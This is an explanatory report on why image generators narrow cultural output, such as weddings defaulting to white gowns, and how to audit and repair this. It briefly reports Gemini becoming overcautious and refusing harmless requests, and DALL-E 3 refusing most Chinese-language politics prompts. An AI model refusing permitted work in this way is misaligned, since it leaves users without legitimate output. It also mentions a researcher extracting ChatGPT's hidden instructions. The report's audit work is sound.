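The result depends heavily on the assumption that the styles are equally common when the prompt is empty. If they are, a white-gown picture must be seven times as likely as a Yoruba one to have the caption "a wedding". That could happen if people caption the first "a wedding" and the second "a Yoruba engagement". But if captions used "a wedding" equally often for all three styles, their shares with an empty prompt would also be 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and guidance would not change the mix at any strength. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the target distribution keeps its group proportions if the guidance signal has the same distribution in every group.

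Guidance can even increase the shares of the less common styles. If the styles' shares with an empty prompt were 85, 10 and 5 per cent, a guidance strength of 2 would reduce the white gown's share from 70 to 49 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that all pictures of one style match the prompt equally well, and that the sampler reaches its target distribution, which real samplers do only approximately. Comparing strengths across papers requires checking how each one counts them. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) starts from zero, so its strength 1 is strength 2 here.

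### What experiments on guidance found

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced this form of guidance and described a trade-off between quality and variety, which later experiments measured. *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (2023) is the closest to the wedding case, because it tested general words that cover many specific kinds of thing. Across seven guidance strengths from 1 to 10, lower strengths generally produced more of the specific kinds. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the strength from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recall and the Vendi score, two measures of variety. Choosing the starting noise more carefully restored some variety at every strength.

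Kim and colleagues used gender to test whether guidance changes each group's share of the images. They prompted three models for faces of people in 33 occupations, at five guidance strengths. For FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across those strengths averaged 15.9 percentage points. Most of the effect occurred at low strengths, so an auditor who compared only strengths 5 and 10 could miss it.

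The direction of the shifts supports the formula over the idea that guidance simply enlarges majorities. On FLUX.2, guidance raised the share of men for 96 per cent of prompts about mostly male occupations, but raised the share of women for only 40 per cent of prompts about mostly female ones. According to the researchers, this is because the model draws women more often than men when the prompt is empty, and guidance pushes away from that. Guidance tended to raise the share of women only when that share was already above about 63 per cent. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, this threshold fell to 50 per cent.

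A strong skew can persist across guidance strengths. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reused the same starting noise at each guidance strength in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lawyers looked mostly masculine and librarians mostly feminine at every strength tested, while scientists stayed near an even split.

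None of these experiments counted wedding traditions, but an auditor who can set the guidance strength could count them with the same design. Kim and colleagues divide the gap from a reference into a part present at strength 1 and a part that guidance adds. If half of real weddings have a white gown, and the model draws one in 86 per cent of pictures at strength 1 and 95 per cent at the default strength, the model accounts for 36 points of the gap and guidance for 9. Pictures made at strength 1 are often less clear, so the auditor should report how many the coders could not classify at each strength.

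### Preference tuning

Preference tuning trains a generator to score highly with a reward model, a program that has learned to predict which pictures people prefer. Even a modest difference in score can remove most of the smaller styles. Some methods add a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving away from the original model. In an idealised case where every picture of a style gets the same score, the result is:

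Tuned share is proportional to original share · exp(score/*β*)

If white-gown pictures score 1 point higher than the others and *β* is 0.5, their share rises from 70 to about 95 per cent. If *β* is 0.25, it rises to over 99 per cent, and with no penalty the model would eventually produce only white-gown pictures.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tuned with existing methods reached high scores while their pictures became more alike in faces, artistic style, layout and tone. The researchers blame biases in the reward models. One commonly used reward model gave a high score to a glossy, overworked picture even though the prompt asked for minimalism. Correcting for such biases during tuning preserved more variety, which supports their explanation. But the 3,200 test prompts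 explicitly ask for particular styles and layouts, so the results show how well models follow varied instructions after tuning, not what they draw by default.

Other work suggests that reward models also favour certain people. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), adjusting pictures to score higher on two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, turned subjects of varied appearance into White ones. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on human preferences score attractive faces higher. Many of these models are built on CLIP, which did not show this pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference training. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic bias from people's choices, through reward models, to video generators.

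These studies make it plausible that preference tuning favours one kind of wedding, but none of them tested that. An auditor could give a reward model equally sharp photographs of weddings from every tradition on the list, each with the caption "a wedding", and compare the scores. If the white-gown photographs consistently scored higher, tuning would be a possible cause. Comparing the generator's pictures from before and after tuning would show whether tuning made white gowns more common.

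### What the training data and their order can do

The best controlled evidence about data is older and comes from models that recognise pictures. For *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues trained SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on different selections from one web collection. One version used only pictures with English captions. Another used pictures from the whole collection, with the non-English captions machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times, on 10 billion examples each time.

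| Test | English captions only | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Naming household objects from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Naming a photograph's country, after 25 examples per country | 23.2% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only model mislabeled Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. Its higher ImageNet score could still lead a developer to think the English filter had improved it. The translated version also had English captions, so its advantage must come largely from the additional pictures and what their captions described, rather than from learning more languages.

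The order of the data mattered too. With English-only data making up a sixth of the training, the model named 49.7 per cent of the landmarks when the researchers mixed that data in throughout, but only 45.9 per cent when they saved it for the end. This short final stage removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of global data. Image generators often finish on smaller, more selective sets, as Mage-Flow did, and a similar loss could affect rare kinds of wedding even if the original collection contained plenty of examples.

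*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by an overlapping team at Google DeepMind. It found that training on 100 billion examples helped most on tests of cultural diversity and did little for many Western-centred ones. It also found that quality filters such as CLIP can reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

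Recognising a landmark is a different task from drawing a wedding, and there is less evidence from generators. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), generators trained on artificial data learned their training examples perfectly but did worse on new combinations when the data were incomplete or unbalanced. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found that the more often "astronaut riding horse" or a similar relation appears in the data, the better Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws it and the worse it draws the reverse. This is a correlation, but it suggests a reason for errors such as showing the groom carrying the bride when her relatives should be carrying her.

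Developers of newer models may also change how often each concept appears in the data before training starts. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes setting a quota of pictures for each concept in a large vocabulary instead of following web frequency. An auditor who has examined only the raw collection therefore does not know the mix of pictures the model was trained on.

### Whether the knowledge is present but unused

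*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that image models often have cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts fail to activate. If this is right, adding more wedding photographs to the training data would help less than making better use of what the model has already learned.

One study tested two multilingual models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, with prompts in 15 languages. Some prompts named only an object, such as a building, and others added a cultural description, such as "Italian". Vision-language models assigned each picture to one of 15 language or regional groups, or marked it as unrecognisable. Adding the cultural description raised the share of pictures assigned to the right group from about 23 to 44 per cent for AltDiffusion and from about 22 to 36 per cent for PEA-Diffusion.

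The researchers then searched the text encoder for units that respond strongly to cultural descriptions. Switching these off in PEA-Diffusion reduced the score from 36 to 8 per cent, close to the 6 per cent expected from guessing among 16 options. Switching off the same number of random units reduced it only to 33 per cent. Amplifying the selected units for prompts that named only the object raised the score from 22 to 34 per cent without retraining the generator.

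This is good evidence that the models had learned some cultural features that they did not use by default, since amplifying a signal cannot supply features the model never learned. But several results point to missing knowledge as well:

- Even with the culture named, more than half the pictures did not look as if they came from the right group. The automatic judge may have caused some of these failures, although it matched real photographs to cultures 92 per cent of the time in a separate and probably easier test.
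- On 100 captions from outside the benchmark, amplification raised PEA-Diffusion's score only from 15 to 22 per cent. With one picture per caption, the margin of error on that gain would be about 11 points. Fine-tuning one layer on pictures from the benchmark raised the score to 35 per cent.
- The random units were a weak control. The selected units were among the most active, while most others responded weakly, so switching off random ones would do less damage whatever their function. Equally active units unrelated to culture would have made a fairer comparison.

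The score is also higher for pictures whose country is easy to identify. A silver milk jug may look much the same in Poland and the Netherlands, so a model that decorated every jug with national patterns would score better while reducing both cultures to stereotypes. Shi and colleagues had experts remove stereotypes from their reference pictures, but a culturally neutral jug still fails the test.

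They call their claim a hypothesis, and the evidence supports it for broad national styles in two models. It does not show that a generator has an unused ability to depict *saat paak*. The prompt ladder tests a single ceremony more directly, because more activation is unlikely to help a model that fails even with the full description.

### What prompt revision adds

All of these causes lie in the image model or its settings. Prompt revision happens before the prompt reaches the image model, and Urman and colleagues designed their study to separate its effects from the model's. They adapted each of their 280 everyday prompts to 31 pairings of a country or territory with a language, such as Switzerland in French. With the originals, that made 8,960 prompts, which they sent to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. For GPT Image 1.5, they chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to revise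 the prompts.

Their markedness score measures how far naming a place moves the revised text from the version with no country:

Markedness = 1 − similarity of the two revised prompts

The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland in Finnish had the highest, reaching 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and several Middle Eastern and North African contexts were close behind. A request set in Finland should produce a different prompt, so a high score is acceptable in itself. The gap between countries is the problem, because a prompt that names no country already gets a revision suited to an American scene.

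The flattening score looks at the words the reviser adds:

Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

*Prevalence* is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of that context. *Spread* is the share of the 280 prompts that receive at least one of that context's ten most distinctive words. If 20 per cent of the words added for Finland are distinctive, and 90 per cent of the prompts contain at least one of the top ten, the score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.55.

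Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. Finland in Swedish reached 0.55 with GPT Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages on every system. The top ten words for these contexts appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of prompts, whatever the topic. A request for a lawyer in Finland came back with snow-dusted buildings. The Swiss words included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue". The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

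The stereotyping in these results affected Western countries as well as non-Western ones. The reviser reduced Finland and Switzerland, both rich European countries, to scenery more consistently than it reduced China or Ukraine to any one theme. Egypt still got pyramids, and Mexico got sombreros. The most heavily stereotyped countries may each have a small set of famous tourist images.

Two features of the score could exaggerate the Finnish and Swiss results. First, snow and mountains fit behind almost any subject, while borscht belongs mainly in pictures of food, so a country with a scenic cliché will have a higher spread. Second, the researchers say that high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the score is an arithmetic mean, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. A context with a prevalence of 0.35 and a spread of 0.60 scores 0.48, below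 the Finnish example's 0.55. With a geometric mean, the square root of the product, it would score 0.46 and the Finnish example 0.42. The exact ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that a few words appear in nearly every prompt.

### Testing the reviser separately

Stereotyped text and stereotyped pictures could appear together without one causing the other. To test this, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT Image's revisions to two image models that don't revise prompts, SDXL-Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used the English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described each picture, and the researchers counted the words in the descriptions.

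| Country named | Word in the description | FLUX.2 with original prompts | FLUX.2 with revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "union", as in Union Jack | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | "rain" | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | "kurta" | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| United States | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

The image model was the same in both columns, so the revised text must have caused the differences. The flattening score for the United Kingdom rose by 34 per cent with SDXL and 52 per cent with FLUX.2, compared with 7 and 1 per cent for the United States.

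India was a partial exception. Both image models produced stereotypical markers such as bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so removing the reviser would not solve the problem. The reviser added other markers, including marigolds, rangoli patterns and the Taj Mahal. SDXL's markedness score for India barely changed, from 0.775 to 0.780.

The word counts are stronger evidence than the markedness scores. With FLUX.2, the largest typical rise in markedness was for the United States, where the reviser added little distinctive vocabulary, so some of the rise probably comes from extra detail of any kind. A third set of prompts, culturally neutral but the same length as the revised ones, would have separated the effect of added detail from that of cultural vocabulary.

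A smaller test on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts ending "in Switzerland". It also compared those prompts with GPT Image's revisions of them. Revision changed the pictures beyond any effect of language and introduced fondue and lederhosen. A Swiss participant in Kiden and colleagues' study had objected to Bavarian lederhosen in pictures of Switzerland, so a language model may be able to introduce that error before the image is generated.

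In the commercial systems, only 33 to 46 per cent of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts, so much of the rest must have come from the image models or the model describing the pictures. Safety filters also narrowed the output. DALL-E 3 refused 72 per cent of Chinese-language politics prompts about China, but fewer than 17 per cent of politics prompts for English-speaking countries.

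The experiment with original and revised prompts tested requests that name a country, so it does not explain the default for "a wedding". An auditor can apply the same method to a few hundred saved revisions of "a wedding" to find out whether the reviser narrows or widens the prompt.

### Changing one stage at a time

With full access, a developer can measure the output after each stage. The figures below are invented.

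| Measured at | White gown | Other traditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 80% | 20% |
| Model before tuning, guidance strength 1 | 82% | 18% |
| The same model, default guidance | 91% | 9% |
| After preference tuning | 96% | 4% |
| With the prompt reviser | 99% | 1% |

Guidance makes the largest difference in percentage points, 9 compared with 3 for the reviser, but the reviser removes a larger share of the remaining pictures of other traditions, three-quarters compared with half. The developer should report both figures, because when one tradition already accounts for nearly all the pictures, a change of a few points can eliminate almost all the others. Detecting the reviser's effect reliably would take more than 400 pictures made with the reviser and as many made without it.

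Reusing starting noise makes some comparisons more efficient, because the auditor can match each picture with its counterpart and count only the pairs that changed. Suppose that 14 of 200 pairs switch to a white gown when guidance rises and two switch away from one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 0.5% of the time.

The stages also interact. If a reviser writes "white gown" into every prompt, changing the guidance will have little effect until the reviser is removed. Each test should therefore start from the full system and, where possible, from the simplest version too. On a commercial product, outsiders can usually test only prompt wording and revision. With an open model, they can also change the guidance. The remaining tests require saved versions of the model or enough computing power to train a small one.

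| Suspected cause | Change | Keep fixed | If more traditions appear | If the mix stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt revision | Replace revised prompts with the original, in a model without a reviser | Image model, noise, guidance | The reviser narrows the output | The image model is narrow without it |
| Guidance | Lower the strength to 1 | Model, prompt, noise | Guidance enlarges the majority | The majority is as large without guidance |
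| Preference tuning | Use the version saved before tuning | Prompt, noise, guidance | Tuning removed variety | An earlier stage is responsible |
| Final training set | Use the version saved before that stage | Prompt, noise, guidance | The final pictures were too uniform | The narrowing came earlier or later |
| Captions | Retrain with "a wedding" in every wedding's caption | Pictures, amount of training | The prompt was not reaching some traditions | Caption wording is not the main cause |
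| Shares in the data | Retrain with equal numbers of each tradition | Caption style, amount of training | The imbalance drives the default | A later stage overrides the data |
| Missing knowledge | Name and describe one tradition in the prompt | Model, settings | The model can draw it but does not by default | The model probably has not learned it |

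## Judging whether a repair works

Researchers have tried repairs at every stage, from the words of the prompt to the finished picture. Most repairs target one of the three failures (absence, error or repetition), and fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Richer prompts

The easiest repair is to give the image model a better description without changing the model itself. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this for names such as *hangari*, a Korean earthenware jar. It looks up the name on Wikipedia, and on the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model then adds the findings to the prompt and scores the new prompt from 0 to 10 on each of clarity, historical background, purpose, visual details and comparison with a familiar object. If the total is 40 or less, the language model suggests improvements and rewrites the prompt, up to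 five times.

The researchers tested 25 names from each of eight countries with Stable Diffusion 2. The 66 participants, between 5 and 12 per country, ranked four pictures made from different versions of the same prompt. The table shows average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| | Plain prompt | Raw text added | Refined for background and purpose | Refined for visual details too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
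| Cultural representation | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 2.18 |
| Match with the description | 2.53 | 2.66 | 2.51 | 2.30 |

The fully refined prompt beat the plain one 61 per cent of the time. Pasting unedited text into the prompt made the pictures match the description less well than adding nothing. Most of the improvement in cultural representation came with the visual details, so a history of a ceremony is probably less useful to an image model than a description of who stands where.

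The gains were largest for the names that appear least often in the training captions. Stable Diffusion 2 could already draw *pho*, the Vietnamese noodle soup, and the extra text changed little. A developer could therefore add text only for names that fail the bare-name test, such as *saat paak*. Adding text can't help with "a wedding", because that prompt names no tradition to look up. The added text also needs checking, since Bayramli and colleagues found that prompts written by a language model sometimes contained false details.

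### Sampling for variety

A developer can also change how the model removes noise. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, keep a memory of the pictures already made for a prompt. At every fifth step, their method estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts its course:

New direction = usual direction + *α* · (direction that raises the Vendi score with earlier pictures) − *β* · (direction that raises the Vendi score with real photographs)

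The *α* term makes the picture differ from earlier ones. The *β* term keeps it close to a few real photographs of the same object, usually two. The researchers tested everyday objects such as cars and cooking pots, with prompts that named a region. These are the average results against the GeoDE photographs:

| | Precision | Recall | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
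| Variety term only | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
| Real photographs only | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.261 |
| Both terms | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

Rewarding variety alone raised recall but made the pictures less realistic and a worse match for the prompt. Some came out in black and white or with unrealistic shapes. The real photographs alone produced about four-fifths of the full method's gain in recall, so most of the benefit came from showing the model good examples. Those examples came from the same collections as the test photographs, which may have raised the scores.

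If the examples were two photographs of white-gown weddings, the generated pictures would stay close to the tradition the developer wants to move beyond. The method could also satisfy its variety term by moving the same bride from a church to a beach, because it measures similarity with CLIP.

The memory also creates a problem for auditors. The variety term does little for someone who asks for a single picture, unless the provider carries the memory over from other users. An auditor who made 200 pictures in one run would therefore see variety that this person never gets. Those pictures would also depend on one another, so the usual confidence intervals would not apply.

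One rival method in the same experiment steered images away from the region's name. It raised both precision and recall on GeoDE, which suggests that the name had been adding clichés. Applied to weddings, the method might remove the palace behind a Kerala bride, but it might also remove the details that make the wedding Keralan.

### Fine-tuning on chosen pictures

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) did this in *SCoFT* with the CCUB dataset, which covers China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, they recruited at least five people with experience of living there. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own or found through Google, for a total of 150 to 200 per country.

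With so few examples, ordinary fine-tuning led Stable Diffusion to reproduce its training pictures. The researchers discouraged this by penalising the model when a detailed caption produced a very different prediction from plainer captions of the same picture. They also had the original model draw its own version of each photograph with the same layout, then trained the new model to produce images more like the photograph and less like the original model's clichéd version.

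Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original model and three fine-tuned versions. Participants in every country preferred all three fine-tuned versions to the original. For cultural representation, the average rank was 3.07 for the original and 1.84 for the full method. For offensiveness, the average ranks were 3.07 and 1.78.

The repair slightly worsened some other results. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose by about 10 per cent. CLIPScore also fell slightly, although the participants thought the fine-tuned pictures matched their prompts better. Liu and colleagues attribute that fall to CLIP's biases.

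Their method aims to make pictures accurate when the prompt names a culture. They show a few pictures for "a photo of a person" that are more varied, but they did not measure what the model draws when the prompt names no culture. The dataset also has few pictures of any one event. If 200 pictures of Nigeria were spread evenly over its nine categories, about 22 would cover religion and festivals for Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and every other tradition.

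In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) worked on a national scale, collecting about 200,000 captioned images for a list of about 8,000 subjects from Russian, Soviet and post-Soviet culture, including samovars and cartoon characters. Machine-written captions often left out the subject's name, as when one described a *kokoshnik*, a traditional headdress, only as a headpiece with intricate patterns. Correcting a machine caption took 5.23 minutes on average and writing a new one took 4.52, so people wrote all the captions from scratch. At that rate, 200,000 captions take about 15,000 hours, far more than most small communities could spare.

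Translating the captions into English then undid some of this work. The Russian word for "cosmonaut" often became "astronaut", which brought American flags into the pictures. Translating "nikah" as "wedding" would similarly remove the word a Muslim couple might type.

Twelve people compared the fine-tuned model, Kandinsky 3.1, with other generators on 120 prompts about Russian culture. It beat four of them, including its predecessor Kandinsky 2.2, and was roughly level with DALL-E 3. These ratings don't isolate the effect of the new data, because the raters didn't compare Kandinsky 3.1 with the same model before fine-tuning. Because the prompts were all about Russian culture, the ratings also don't measure whether the model became worse at drawing other cultures.

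### A regional system

Some developers build a whole system for one region. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that includes an image generator. The team wrote more than 23,000 search terms, collected over two million images and kept about 480,000 to fine-tune FLUX.1-schnell, an open model. A separate program translates Arabic prompts into English, and another rewrites prompts to fit local norms.

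The developers distinguish the model's knowledge, such as whether it can draw Doha's Museum of Islamic Art, from its preference, which is what it draws when a prompt leaves the clothes or setting open. They set out to improve both, so the change in the model's defaults is deliberate.

The team tested the result with 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arabic and Islamic settings. Google's Gemini scored one picture per prompt from 0 to 100 on each of 12 criteria, and the team combined these scores into broader ones.

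| | Overall | Following instructions | Cultural compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, before fine-tuning | 78.32 | 72.70 | 78.90 |
| Fanar's new generator | 83.76 | 78.35 | 85.49 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 84.08 | 83.52 | 78.59 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 92.56 | 96.94 | 85.15 |

The 6.6-point gain in cultural compliance over the base model is the most useful result, because the judge and the prompts were the same. The 0.34-point lead over ChatGPT means much less. Abbas and colleagues estimate the error from repeated judging at less than 0.1 points, but that estimate doesn't include any bias in Gemini, the judge, and no panel of people from the region checked its scores.

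ChatGPT scored nearly the same, which also shows that a general system can do well on regional prompts. Fanar's advantage may lie in short prompts that don't mention the region, such as the benchmark's "Man drinking tea from a small glass". In pictures of people in Arab settings, the new generator more reliably drew a *thobe* and *ghutra*, the robe and headdress worn by men in the Gulf.

The compliance score includes correct clothing and modesty, so it could penalise a faithful picture of a Lebanese Christian bride with bare shoulders. An auditor should test a regional system on traditions within its region as well as outside it.

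### Editing the finished picture

Users often try to repair a picture by asking for changes. *Exposing Blindspots* tested this with editing models from the same five families as its generators. The researchers gave the models a generated picture and the instruction "Change the image to represent" a subject in a particular country. They then repeated the instruction on each result, for five rounds in all.

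Seventeen raters, two from India and three from each of the other five countries, scored the original picture and the edited versions from rounds one, three and five. By round five, the raters' scores had fallen by 44 per cent on average while CLIPScore had risen by 0.7 per cent, so a developer who checked only CLIPScore would have thought the edits were working.

The raters' score averages image quality and cultural representation, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was cultural. The score fell by 54 per cent for the United States and 55 per cent for Nigeria, which suggests that much of the damage was general. An automatic measure of visual appeal also fell, so not every standard measure missed the decline. Stable Diffusion 3.5's score fell by only about 3 per cent, while the scores of the other four models each fell by about half.

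The pictures are clearer evidence of a cultural problem. In a separate test that asked for a country's style, one model often changed the colours or added national symbols when it should have changed the clothes and buildings. Image-editing models often turned scenes for other countries into drawings or paintings but kept American ones photographic. A user who asks for "a Yoruba wedding" and then keeps saying "more Yoruba" could get brighter colours around the same couple.

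These editors date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, edits more consistently and retains more detail, so the loss may be smaller in current products. An auditor can check this by having people score the picture after every round of edits. Until then, starting again with a better prompt is safer than correcting the same picture repeatedly.

### When added variety overrides the prompt

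A repair that adds variety without checking the context can produce wrong images. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, since its users live all over the world. But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts with a particular historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

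The original aim was reasonable for an open prompt such as "a wedding", but it was a mistake to apply it when the user had already specified the tradition, as in "a samurai's wedding in 1700". Some prompts narrow the tradition without naming it. "My grandparents' wedding in a Punjabi village" rules out most of a worldwide list, although it could describe a Sikh, Hindu or Muslim wedding.

*ChatGPT image bias*, a newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), reports that OpenAI introduced a system-level change in 2022 for DALL-E 2 requests that described people without giving race or gender. Instructions that a researcher extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 assigned different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", but that rule had disappeared a month later. The rule in effect used equal shares as the reference distribution, which can't suit every country and period.

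Popular AI reports that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the demographics in GPT‑4o's pictures might not match those of particular places or cultures, and said the system should follow explicit user preferences. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes filters that block some requests before generation and a check on the finished picture. Such filters could cause refusals, so a retest has to count refusals.

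Rewriting prompts can hurt users who know exactly what they want. Popular AI cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images, and automatic prompt revision removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. The task did not involve culture, but the result is a good reason to leave detailed prompts alone.

### Showing several traditions, asking, or using location

When a prompt really is open, a developer has to decide how to choose among traditions. Asking the user is the most accurate method, but it adds a step for everyone. Let *m* be the share of users who want something other than the default. Asking saves effort overall if:

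*m* · (effort of correcting a wrong picture) > effort of answering a question

If 30 of 100 users want another tradition, asking every user which one they want saves effort overall only if replacing a wrong picture takes more than about 3.3 times as much effort as answering the question. If a new picture takes a minute and an answer takes five seconds, the ratio would be 12, well above that threshold.

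A menu has the same problem as the list. If its only options are "Western", "Indian" and "Chinese", it flattens cultures. An open question such as "What kind of wedding?" avoids this, but when another program sends the request automatically, no user is there to answer.

Showing several traditions in each set of images avoids having to ask the user a question, but each set can cover only a few. Suppose a product always includes one white-gown wedding in a set of four and draws the other three at random from 19 traditions, including Khasi. A Khasi wedding would then appear in about 16 per cent of sets (3 in 19). That is much better than never, but most Khasi users would still have to ask for one.

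Guessing the tradition from the user's location adds no work for the user, but a wrong guess is hard to notice because the system doesn't show its reasoning. Location is better used to order the options in a menu than to choose the picture. A sensible design would ask the user in a chat, show a range of traditions where the product returns several pictures, and label each picture with the tradition it is meant to show. The label lets a user correct the choice and lets an auditor tell whether the system chose the wrong tradition or drew the right one badly.

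### A retest plan

The retest should use the same list, reference distribution and coding rules as the original audit. The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as success and how much harm elsewhere is acceptable.

1. **Keep some prompts secret.** Before the repair, divide the prompts into two sets and give the developer only one. If the improvement appears only on the prompts the developer has seen, the repair has not solved the general problem.
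2. **Measure all three failures.** Make at least 200 pictures of "a wedding" to test for absence. Test named traditions for errors, then measure how often the correct pictures repeat one scene.
3. **Include traditions outside the repair.** If the developer added Yoruba photographs, test Igbo weddings too, because the model may start to draw one as the other. Test white-gown weddings as well.
4. **Use prompts that fix the context.** Include a place, a period or a stated tradition, and count both unwanted changes and refusals.
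5. **Check image quality separately.** Ask raters which of two pictures looks better made, without telling them which system drew it, and count distorted pictures.
6. **Mix old and new pictures in one session.** Raters may become stricter with practice, so comparing new ratings with last year's could hide an improvement.
7. **Repeat the test after each model update.** A prompt that repaired the old model may be unnecessary or harmful in the new one.

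To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in fidelity from 80 to 70 per cent, an auditor needs about 290 pictures from before the repair and 290 from after it. With 20 traditions, about one comparison will look significant by chance alone at the usual 5 per cent level. The auditor should therefore retest any surprising result with new pictures before attributing it to the repair.

### When coverage improves and fidelity falls

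In this invented example, a developer fine-tunes an image generator on a few hundred photographs of Hindu, Chinese and Yoruba weddings. The auditor makes 200 pictures of "a wedding" before and after the fine-tuning, and 100 for each named tradition.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "A wedding": white-gown pictures | 184 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| "A wedding": Hindu, Chinese and Yoruba pictures | 10, 4 and 2 | 30, 25 and 25 |
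| Effective number of traditions | 1.42 | 3.04 |
| Correct pictures among those three traditions | 12 of 16 | 28 of 80 |
| "A Yoruba wedding": correct pictures | 70 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| "An Igbo wedding": correct pictures | 66 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Correct Yoruba pictures that repeat one scene | 28 of 70 | 39 of 52 |

The repair succeeds by the coverage measure, but most of the variety it adds consists of mistakes. The effective number has more than doubled, and pictures of the three added traditions have risen from 16 to 80. Only 28 of those 80 are correct, and the number of wrong ones has risen from 4 to 52.

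Prompts that name a culture have also become less reliable. The share of correct pictures fell by 18 percentage points for Yoruba weddings, with a margin of error of about 13, and by 25 points for Igbo weddings, which the developer did not include in the repair. If the errors show Igbo brides in Yoruba cloth, the new photographs have probably displaced some of what the model had learned. The correct Yoruba pictures also repeat one scene 75 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent, which might mean the model is copying a small training set.

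The developer should not release this version. The original model already drew Yoruba weddings correctly 70 per cent of the time when the prompt named them, so its main fault was leaving them out when the prompt named no tradition, and fine-tuning was the wrong repair. A prompt reviser could instead name one of the three traditions in 80 of the 200 open requests. If the original model drew all three as well as it drew Yoruba weddings, about 56 of those 80 pictures would be correct, twice as many as after fine-tuning. Igbo couples who named their own ceremony would get the same pictures as before fine-tuning.
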